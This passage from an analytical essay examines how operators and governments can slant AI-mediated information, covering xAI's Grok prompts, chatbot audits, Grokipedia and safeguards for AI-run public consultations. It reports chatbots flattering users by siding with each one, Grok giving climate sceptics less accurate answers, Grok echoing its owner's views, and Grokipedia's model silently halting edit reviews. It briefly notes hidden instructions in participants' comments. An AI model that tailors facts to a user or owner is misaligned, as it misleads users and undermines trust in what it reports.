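The operator can slant the answers directly. The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also drafts notes on X.

In 2025 the New York Times had Grok answer the same 41 political questions under each of the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the test and the prompt changes. In May an employee, apparently acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public until xAI disabled it. In June a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America more deadly. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

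By 6 July xAI had used the prompt to tell Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also told it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

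One of the 41 questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say. Under the July prompt, it answered that data and analysis suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. This answer was about the number of incidents, while the one that had annoyed Musk's followers was about how deadly the violence was. An instruction can therefore change what "the data" appear to show partly by changing what the model counts.

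By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The instructions steered the answers only crudely, and the net shift was smaller than the headline suggests.

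This is close to the test of changing only who controls the system. A version of Grok sold to businesses without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. There is also evidence of intent, since Musk announced that he would change the answers, while xAI kept describing Grok as politically neutral.

Musk's defence is that Grok had been too "woke" and he was correcting it, and some evidence supports him. Timoneda cites an audit that placed 25 of 26 language models in the left-libertarian quarter of a popular political questionnaire, although such results depend heavily on how the researcher words the prompt. But the instruction "Be politically incorrect" only told the model to move in one direction. An honest correction would have named the claims that were wrong, or set a standard that could also count against the right.

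Grok 4, released that July, showed that an owner's opinions can affect a chatbot's answers without any such instruction. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*, 2025).

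xAI publishes these prompts, which helps outsiders study them. *Don't Change My View* (2025) rewrote the published Grok 4 prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and its method for auditing ideological bias also seemed to work on this long, realistic prompt. The test covered only one altered prompt, with a strong slant that the researchers had chosen themselves.

### How accurately chatbots report expert agreement

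Timoneda tested whether chatbots keep to an expert consensus when the user doubts it, using 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from different developers scored the replies, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding. On climate change, a score of 10 means the reply matches the scientific consensus.

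| System | User who revealed nothing | Strong sceptic | User who strongly accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Gemma (Google) | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok (xAI) | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Four of the systems gave almost the same answer to everyone. Gemma's score leaves out its refusals, and Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its replies to sceptics. Grok usually told sceptics that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is. In about a quarter of its replies to them, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Pressing Grok moved its answer 0.85 points towards the consensus each time, so a sceptic who accepted the first reply got the least accurate one.

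Most of the systems did well, but on an easy case. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree, and so do experts on vaccine safety, where Timoneda found a similar pattern. The scores don't show whether a chatbot would report a 70% majority of economists as "economists agree". The study also didn't test claims about public opinion. There is reason to distrust such claims, because the simulated surveys made the public look less divided than it is. Researchers could check chatbots' claims by asking them for levels of support and comparing the replies with new polls.

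The systems differed much more on questions without a consensus. Asked about abortion law, GPT took a position in 93% of its replies and leaned towards the user's side. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strong conservatives and about 3% of those to everyone else. But every system sided with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on politics is a matter of policy rather than an inability to take sides.

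These policies can change without notice. In February 2026, Grok 3 sided with both liberal and conservative users on abortion, when it answered at all. By July, Grok 4.3 sided only with conservatives. The average score, counting refusals as neutral, only moved from 5.10 to 4.72 on a ten-point scale, so an audit that reported only the average would not have shown the change. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the February test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

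A chatbot that agrees with every user can tell two neighbours with opposing views that the evidence supports each of them. This flattery isn't capture, because it doesn't serve any one faction. Flattering only one side comes much closer. In either case, neither neighbour sees the other's answer, whereas critics of a government summary or a note on X at least have a common text to argue about.

### Grokipedia's sources and slant

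Grokipedia is a public encyclopedia written by xAI's model. It launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 it had more than six million. Musk presented it as a less biased competitor to Wikipedia.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles within days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, credits Mantzarlis with the finding that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors drew up the blacklist and keep those sources out of their own articles, so Wikipedia would do well on this measure even if the list were unfair. Stronger evidence comes from DiResta's finding that Grokipedia's article on vaccines and autism gave the most prominence to discredited researchers with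 retracted papers, which could easily lead a reader to think that experts were divided.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), the largest test of political slant, compares Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,614 American politicians. Software estimated, sentence by sentence, whether the author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies then available leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic biographies differed little on average.

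Koch and Posztos explain this by the politicians' own ideology. For members of Congress, past and present, they used a score based on voting records that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The gap between the encyclopedias roughly follows a line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

One study concludes that Grokipedia shifts its portrayals of politicians towards both ends of the political spectrum without favouring a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as their supporters would. Republicans whose races attracted money from Musk's political action committee showed no detectable extra shift, though that comparison involved only 58 people.

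The formula makes their conclusion look a little generous. A politician at +0.5 moves right by 0.18, while one at −0.5 moves left by only 0.05, and one at zero moves right by 0.067. If Grokipedia only stretched the spectrum, the politician at zero would not move. But zero on this scale is only a rough midpoint, and if Wikipedia leans left, part of the shift would be a correction. The software also can't reliably distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions in more detail.

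Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks. Readers can suggest corrections, which the model accepts or rejects, but for months it made no decisions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision after late April. Among about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April, none had changed. A mass rewrite in March had also caused the public log to relabel many accepted edits as rejected, although several of those changes were still in the articles.

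By 30 September the model was again checking some of the encyclopedia's articles and processing suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In November, Koch and Posztos still found the slant, with almost exactly the same average shifts for the same politicians as in February.

Critics of Croatian Wikipedia could appeal to people outside that edition, but nobody outside xAI can overrule Grokipedia's model. Grokipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson report a March 2026 estimate that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited it most often. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations, so Grokipedia's share is small, but xAI's choices can still affect its competitors' answers.

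### What governments require of models

The American government has used its power as a customer to set rules for the language models that federal agencies buy. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires these models to be truthful about facts, to admit uncertainty, and to be neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's stated reason is that the government shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and American founders in its pictures.

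In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Suppliers must provide basic documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier won't comply, the supplier may have to pay to remove the model.

The order gives suppliers considerable freedom. A developer may build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily see them, and it can meet the disclosure requirement by releasing documents such as its system prompt. But an official still has to decide what counts as ideology, and the order's examples all come from the American left. Someone who shares the president's views will see a list of known distortions, while an opponent will see one side's opinions defined as bias and the other's treated as neutral.

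Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China must follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state. The measures also call for accuracy and forbid discrimination. Their stated aims are national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

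A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A provider therefore can't meet the standard by making its model refuse to discuss politics, because the model has to answer acceptably on those subjects.

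*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) cites journalists who found that Chinese models tended to repeat official accounts, while Russian ones often refused to answer and claimed to be neutral. Each country's models also avoided the other country's politics. Asmolov calls this evidence partial. It fits the results for DeepSeek, a Chinese system that was as accurate as any on climate change, a subject where the Chinese state has little reason to object to accurate answers. A model can be trustworthy on most subjects and controlled on a few, so a good average score is little evidence that it can be trusted on those few.

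Asmolov's main subject is fact-checking that serves a state. Russia's "War on Fakes" project uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that suit the government and dismiss others as manipulation. During the pandemic, the state-sponsored Coronafake asked the public to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including casualty figures. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government cited AI-altered protest photographs as proof that the protests were staged. Even if the photographs were fake, that would not show that the protests were.

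The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that the state-sponsored Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not evidence of a working system. Governments that want national AI models say they need protection from foreign interference, and the BRICS group, which includes Russia and China, also presents such models as a defence against cultural homogenisation. European policymakers have related worries about depending on foreign technology, and Asmolov considers those worries valid.

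Of the American, Chinese and Russian governments, the American one has the least leverage over AI companies. A company can turn down federal contracts and keep its other customers, although if it sells everyone the same model, the government's terms may affect those customers too. China can keep a service from being offered to the public. Russia sponsors its own fact-checkers and has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which would remove some of the systems that Russians could use for comparison. But foreign systems don't always help users get around censorship. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, but only 19% when asked in English.

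### Whose agreement counts

Musk, Trump and the Chinese government all say they want accurate answers. They and their critics disagree partly about whose judgement a model should treat as the standard. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, the information researcher Elise Silva argues that finding and presenting information can never be neutral, because somebody's information always gets priority. An operator therefore has to choose whose information to prioritise, though some choices are better than others.

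Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether experts agree that newborns need a hepatitis B shot. The chatbot could report the view of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the replacement vaccine committee or health authorities across Europe, and these may differ. It could instead count individual doctors, but including everyone who has written on the subject would give weight to some who know little about it, and including only vaccine specialists would invite the objection that they have a stake in the answer.

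An instruction to be neutral also doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer questions about the public. In the town with the disputed bridge, the chatbot could still report the majority's choice, the option with support on both banks or the engineers' advice.

Asmolov proposes that AI systems present competing interpretations instead of ruling on what is true. He says this doesn't make all claims equally valid. It would also give a government less to take over than a single official verdict would. But the operator would still decide which interpretations to include and how much space each gets. Presenting several views can also mislead readers, as Grokipedia's vaccine article does by giving space to more than one.

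Gemma avoided flattering climate sceptics by refusing to answer, but its refusals also meant that the people most likely to be wrong about the evidence heard it less often than others did.

A chatbot could instead name the group behind each figure, reporting that nine of the ten engineers would close the bridge and that 70 of the 100 residents would approve of replacing it. Readers could check both figures and decide which group they care about. The operator would still choose which figure came first, and many people would read only that one.

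## Institutional safeguards and what they cost

A chatbot can state which group each figure comes from and still mislead people if its operator also chose the group, wrote the question and decided how to use the answer. Institutional safeguards divide these choices among more people or leave some of them to chance. These safeguards take time and money, and a faction can exploit most of them.

### Choosing people by lot

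A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen members of the public who discuss a policy question, usually with help from experts. Random selection protects the choice of whose views count, because a faction cannot send its own members or flood the process with invented people. Ireland legalised same-sex marriage and abortion after assemblies discussed them and voters approved both changes in referendums.

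Stratified selection is the simplest way to make a small panel resemble the public. The organisers divide the population into groups and draw from each in proportion to its size. For a ten-person panel in the town with the disputed bridge, they would draw six names from the north bank and four from the south.

A panel cannot represent every combination of traits once organisers add enough of them. Six traits with four possible values each make 4,096 combinations, far more than the seats on any panel. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that organisers often set quotas for single traits or a few combinations instead. A panel can meet such quotas and still leave out some groups. For example, a panel of ten with five women and five graduates may meet both quotas even if every graduate is a woman, which leaves no male graduates.

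In *How representative is it really?*, Redman responds to critics who raise this problem, as well as small samples and the bias that arises when many people decline to take part. On a panel of 100, chance alone typically moves a result near 50% by about five percentage points, so a vote of 53 to 47 is weak evidence of what most of the public would decide.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who accept. Too many of these volunteers are graduates, so to meet the panel's quotas, the selection software has to give volunteers from scarce groups a better chance. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) studied a case with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, where the average chance of selection was 6.4%. A widely used older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or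 less, while their algorithm gave everyone at least 2.6%.

Many different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance while favouring different combinations of people, so whoever writes the software has to choose among them. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) remove that choice in *Maximally Random Sortition* by picking at random from all the panels that meet the quotas. This gives the same result as drawing names blindly and starting again until a panel fits, but is much faster. Their method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

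The organisers still choose the quotas. Suppose a larger town also has 60% of its people on the north bank. If 10% of invited northerners accept but only 5% of invited southerners do, northerners make up 75% of the volunteers. If the quotas cover age and sex but not the side of the river, northerners will probably hold about three-quarters of the seats.

Volunteers can also lie about themselves. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), someone who guesses which traits are scarce and falsely claims them can sometimes raise their chance of selection to 100%. The paper proves that, in large pools, its method limits this gain about as well as any method can.

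A lottery could also choose the people who approve a consultation's themes or audit a chatbot's answers. This would stop a minister from picking them individually, but whoever defined "qualified" could still bias the list of candidates. Overseers without technical training would also depend on the operator's staff to explain the system.

### The question, the briefing and the experts

Even a perfectly selected panel answers a question that somebody else wrote. *citizens assemblies and wpr some thoughts* (2024) argues that an assembly's recommendations always reflect how the organisers framed the problem. If a council asks whether a new bridge should have two lanes or four, for example, it has already ruled out repairing the old one. The council could also steer the panel towards a new bridge by putting the old bridge's repair bills in the briefing, leaving out the price of a new one, and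 inviting only engineers who build bridges.

Participants can push back by questioning the experts, but with hundreds of participants, a moderator usually picks a few of their questions. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) tested how fairly moderators had done this in past deliberations run by a Stanford laboratory. Under its proportional standard, if 200 people can ask ten questions, any 20 who share a concern should have at least one question that addresses it. Software that chose among the participants' own questions generally met this standard better than the moderators did, and so did a language model that wrote combined questions.

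The comparison favours the selection software because its designers built it to maximise the score they then used to judge it. The score is also based on the assumption that people care about a question to the extent it resembles their own. A moderator might reasonably drop a popular question that an expert had already answered. Still, the software would make it harder for a moderator to filter out hostile questions.

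This safeguard would not help against an organiser who controls the choice of experts. Opposing sides could each write part of the briefing and call some of the witnesses, but this would take longer and favour the side that can afford better speakers.

### A share of the text for each viewpoint

Instead of fitting everyone into one consensus statement, the operator can publish several, giving each viewpoint space in proportion to its support. This protects the stages where the operator combines opinions and writes the result. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a way to do this with a language model and proved what it guarantees.

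Suppose the model writes five statements for 100 people, and the software matches each statement with 20 of them. If any group of 20 would all rate some possible statement at 4 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6, the method guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement that they rate at 4 or higher. The same holds for any other rating, even if nobody has proposed the statement that the group would rate that highly.

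The procedure has two steps, which the software repeats:

1. The model writes the statement that its 20th-strongest supporter rates as highly as possible.
2. The software matches that statement with the 20 people who like it most and sets them aside.

The guarantee follows from what happens in the first round in which the software sets aside any of the 20 people with a shared view. All 20 were still available when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they would all rate at 4 or higher. If it wrote a different statement, at least 20 people must have rated that one at 4 or higher. The software sets aside only the 20 strongest supporters, so any group member set aside in that round also rated the statement at 4 or higher.

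The guarantee is modest. If 40 people share a view, at least 21 of them must reach the threshold, because leaving 20 below it would break the guarantee. The other 19 may still get statements they dislike, and the guarantee doesn't cover a group of only 19.

An operator could affect whether a small group is represented by choosing the number of statements. Among 100 people, a group needs 20 members to claim one of five statements but only 10 to claim one of ten, so a group of 15 would qualify only in the second case. The operator should therefore fix the number before reading the responses. The method also depends on checking identities, because a faction could add 20 invented people to 80 real ones and claim one of five statements.

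The proof assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings exactly. In a test on abortion policy, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale and put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order. The model was poor at finding groups of people likely to agree, so the researchers used separate clustering software.

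They then used 100 Americans' answers to produce five statements and showed them to 100 other people. Eighty-four of the second group said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is encouraging for a subject as divisive as abortion. But Americans' positions on abortion are unusually familiar, and a model might do worse on a local dispute that hardly appears in its training text.

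In a follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their version also divides a fixed number of words among the statements. If nine people share an opinion and one disagrees, the majority gets nine-tenths of the text, so the two views don't look equally common.

Researchers tested their system, PROSE, on online drug reviews and on suggestions from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For each set of responses, they took 100 alternative statements and counted how many broke the guarantee. A statement broke the guarantee if a large enough group would have preferred it to the ones its members got.

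| Responses | PROSE | A single prompt to the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings only | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green suggestions | 5% | 13% |

PROSE did much better than simply asking the model for a proportional summary, but GPT-4o estimated the reviewers' and residents' ratings, and nobody asked them directly. This evaluation used a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, and the two prompts' estimates had a fairly low correlation. If the model underestimates how much critics would like a blunt statement, the operator can follow the procedure exactly and still underrepresent them. Boehmer and colleagues warn about this bias and about hidden instructions in participants' comments, and say their work should at most inform decisions.

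### Separate bodies, appeals and minority reports

Separation of powers would prevent one faction from controlling every step. One body would set the question, another would run the software, and a third would decide what to do with the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes part of this arrangement, in which an authority sets the scope of a decision and an outside organisation often runs the public process, much as a supplier runs an election system.

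Their Democracy Levels framework grades how much power the authority gives up:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority decides alone |
| 1 | The public advises when the authority chooses to ask, on a question the authority has set |
| 2 | The public process produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The decision is binding |
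| 4 | A condition fixed in advance, such as a plan to release a new AI model, starts a binding process |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

The Canadian consultation was at level 1, so the ministry controlled the timing, the question and the interpretation. Higher levels take these choices away from the authority but also make the verdict more valuable to a faction. Ovadya and colleagues accept that a binding decision can be dangerous if the process is unrepresentative or easy to manipulate.

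Some evidence for separation comes from cases where it was missing. The group that ran Croatian Wikipedia controlled both the elections and the accounts meant to detect false voters. In Argentina, the statistics office that published the false inflation rate also judged the private economists who disputed it. Separation can still fail if one minister appoints the heads of all three bodies, or if the company running the software wants another contract. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that public bodies often lack technical staff and routinely waive their right to audit suppliers or use it poorly, though it gives no figures.

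A right of appeal protects the sorting and writing stages. DSIT's public record for Consult lists no appeals process, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions, and refers complaints to individual departments. But how a tool sorts responses can affect what ministers read. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the software categorised their contributions and letting them correct its summary before it reaches the people who will use it.

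If 1% of 50,000 respondents appealed and each case took 20 minutes, staff would need about 167 hours. An organised group could file thousands of appeals to delay an unwelcome result, so the operator might have to investigate a random sample and look for patterns. Respondents would also need a way to challenge the list of themes. If the council merged three objections into "harm to residents and shops", a shopkeeper's complaint would be in the right category, so an appeal about that response alone would fail.

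A minority report gives dissenters space beside the verdict. When readers see both texts together, an operator can less easily pass off a majority's view as everyone's. A well-funded group could also use a minority report to make a settled question look open. The operator could limit this by requiring each report to have support from a minimum share of participants and printing that share at the top, but the threshold would prevent smaller groups from publishing their dissent this way.

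### Several systems on the same responses

An operator could also give the same responses to several independent systems and publish every important difference between their results. The extra computing would be cheap, as Consult's costs show, but people would still need to check each result.

Agreement between systems is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three systems has a 10% chance of missing an important objection. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But if a shared weakness makes them all miss it 8% of the time, the chance is at least 80 times as high, and a report of their disagreements would not reveal the omission.

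Systems from different companies can easily share weaknesses. Their developers train them on much of the same public text and tune them in similar ways, and two products with different names may use the same underlying model. All 18 models tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had the same bias against people who considered themselves a minority, so running three of them would not have removed it.

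Using another model as the judge may not help either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a test with 2,000 expert evaluations in which model judges consistently overrated models' answers, so it recommends human raters. People reading a random sample of responses would also make mistakes, but probably different ones. Cavallo's supermarket prices were similarly independent of Argentina's official data.

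An operator could also choose two rival systems that usually agree with its own, and an industry could fund one that always finds disagreement. Letting supporters and opponents of a policy each nominate a system would reduce the first risk. But readers could then face conflicting verdicts with no good way to choose between them, as American parents do with vaccine schedules.

### What operators have to disclose

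Outsiders need information to use most of these safeguards. British, American and European rules require different kinds.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What they must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Government bodies that use algorithmic tools | A tool's purpose, owner, model, method, tests, risks and human review |
| US inventories of AI uses | Federal agencies | A list of the ways they use AI |
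| US Administrative Procedure Act | Agencies proposing a rule | The main facts, data and assumptions behind it, including those in a computer model |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms | The main factors that rank content, assessments of systemic risks, audit reports, and data for approved researchers |
| EU AI Act | Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest | That AI produced the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

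The British record on Consult is fairly detailed, but it covers the tool, not a particular consultation, so it wouldn't show that a department had merged three objections to its policy into one.

Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* proposes asking US agencies to disclose more about how they use AI. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the federal personnel office eleven questions about a proposed rule, covering which AI product the office had used, its training data, the prompts and outputs, what staff did with the outputs, how they checked quality, and whether outsiders had been involved. The prompts and outputs would help most in detecting capture, because critics who also had the public comments could rerun the analysis. Ascher concedes that existing law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but argues that they probably have to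 give a reasoned reply to comments that make the legal case for disclosure.

The Digital Services Act applies to X and Facebook but not to a ministry's own consultation tool. Under the AI Act, a ministry that publishes an AI-written summary doesn't have to label it as AI-generated if an official reviews the text and the ministry takes editorial responsibility for it. Without the label, the public might not know that the summary's omissions were made by AI.

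None of these rules clearly requires an operator to publish the prompts it rejected, so a department that tried ten prompts could publish one and appear completely open. Publishing the prompt before the consultation closes would be better, because officials could not yet know which wording would suit them. They might still need to change it if the responses raised something unexpected, and they could then publish the results from both versions.

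### An outside audit of the Canadian summaries

Outsiders can audit a public consultation when the government publishes the responses, as Mahajan (2026) does in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*. The audit covers two of the Canadian consultation's eight subjects, with 2,496 responses on education and skills and 2,757 on safety and trust. The government had summarised each subject in six sentences.

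Software converted every response and every sentence of the summaries into numbers that represent meaning. Each response's coverage score was its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary. For comparison, Mahajan replaced the summary with six randomly chosen responses and repeated this 2,000 times. The official summaries scored 9.1% lower than the random sets on education and 8.0% lower on trust.

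Mahajan classifies 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust as effectively excluded, but the definition largely determines these figures. Participants count as excluded if they score more than one standard deviation below the average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about 16% of people always do, however good the summary is.

The pattern of exclusion is more informative. The cutoff excluded 78.6% of responses in the group that criticised educational technology and 88.1% in the group that distrusted technology and its oversight, but none in a group about skills for the digital economy. This supports Geist's finding that the government's summary played down disagreement.

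Part of the gap may come from style. A short, angry response will differ from official prose even if the summary mentions its point, and Mahajan found that length and tone affected the scores. Random responses have a stylistic advantage because they resemble other responses. People would need to read a sample of the low-scoring responses to see how many of the objections were missing from the summary. The audit also provides no evidence that anyone deliberately removed criticism.

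An operator could use Mahajan's free auditing tool to improve a draft, but could also use it to learn how to satisfy the measure. A vague sentence that uses the critics' vocabulary might raise their scores without reporting what they wanted. An auditor could prevent this by keeping the exact test secret until publication, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

### Public institutions or competing companies

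In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Weinberg argues that the technology for large-scale deliberation already exists but that governments can't yet control it properly. The article calls for skilled public staff, international certification, independent audits and publicly funded open-source platforms. International monitors have standards for election technology, but nothing similar exists for AI that summarises what citizens want. Weinberg would bar tools that preserve dissenting and uncommon views less well than human analysts do. A certifier would first have to measure how well human analysts preserve such views, since the Transport Department found no study comparing the themes that different human teams identify.

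R Street prefers competing private systems without official status. It objects to the European approach, which it describes as relying on approved fact-checkers and regulatory audits. It argues that official fact-checkers, even accurate ones, give governments a permanent way to pressure private speech. It cites *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use regulatory power to coerce private companies into suppressing speech. It also warns that differing state laws would burden small developers most.

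Argentina's experience with its statistics office supports R Street's worry. A body that certified AI as fair to minorities would attract factions too, because its certificate could make a biased tool more convincing.

R Street's main example of open competition has weakened, because X turned out to run the accounts that now write most of the AI notes. R Street could study the system only because X chose to publish its data, and Meta has published less. R Street supports both a federal framework based on transparency and performance and public funding for the statistics that fact-checkers use.

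Competition also works only where people can switch, as someone who distrusts Grok can by asking another chatbot. A citizen who distrusts a ministry's summary can't choose another ministry. Ovadya and colleagues similarly would leave most choices about AI to individuals, but they see a stronger case for democratic control when a decision affects third parties, people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Official consultations often meet all three conditions.

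Ovadya and colleagues want companies to use democratic processes too, partly because regulation is slow and politicians may try to entrench their own power. Some companies have begun. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, although its members are not meant to represent the public and its advice on general policy is not binding. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles to guide an AI system, and used one of those principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this exercise at level 1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the answers. A company could advertise such an exercise as public control, but stating its level would make the exaggeration easier to spot.

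A regulator could require X and Meta to publish rejected notes, and ministries to publish consultation responses with personal details removed, without ruling on what is true or what the public wants. Such a rule could fit both Weinberg's call for audits and R Street's support for transparency. A faction that captured this regulator could still harass rivals with demands for data or ignore its allies' omissions, but it would have no official verdict to announce.
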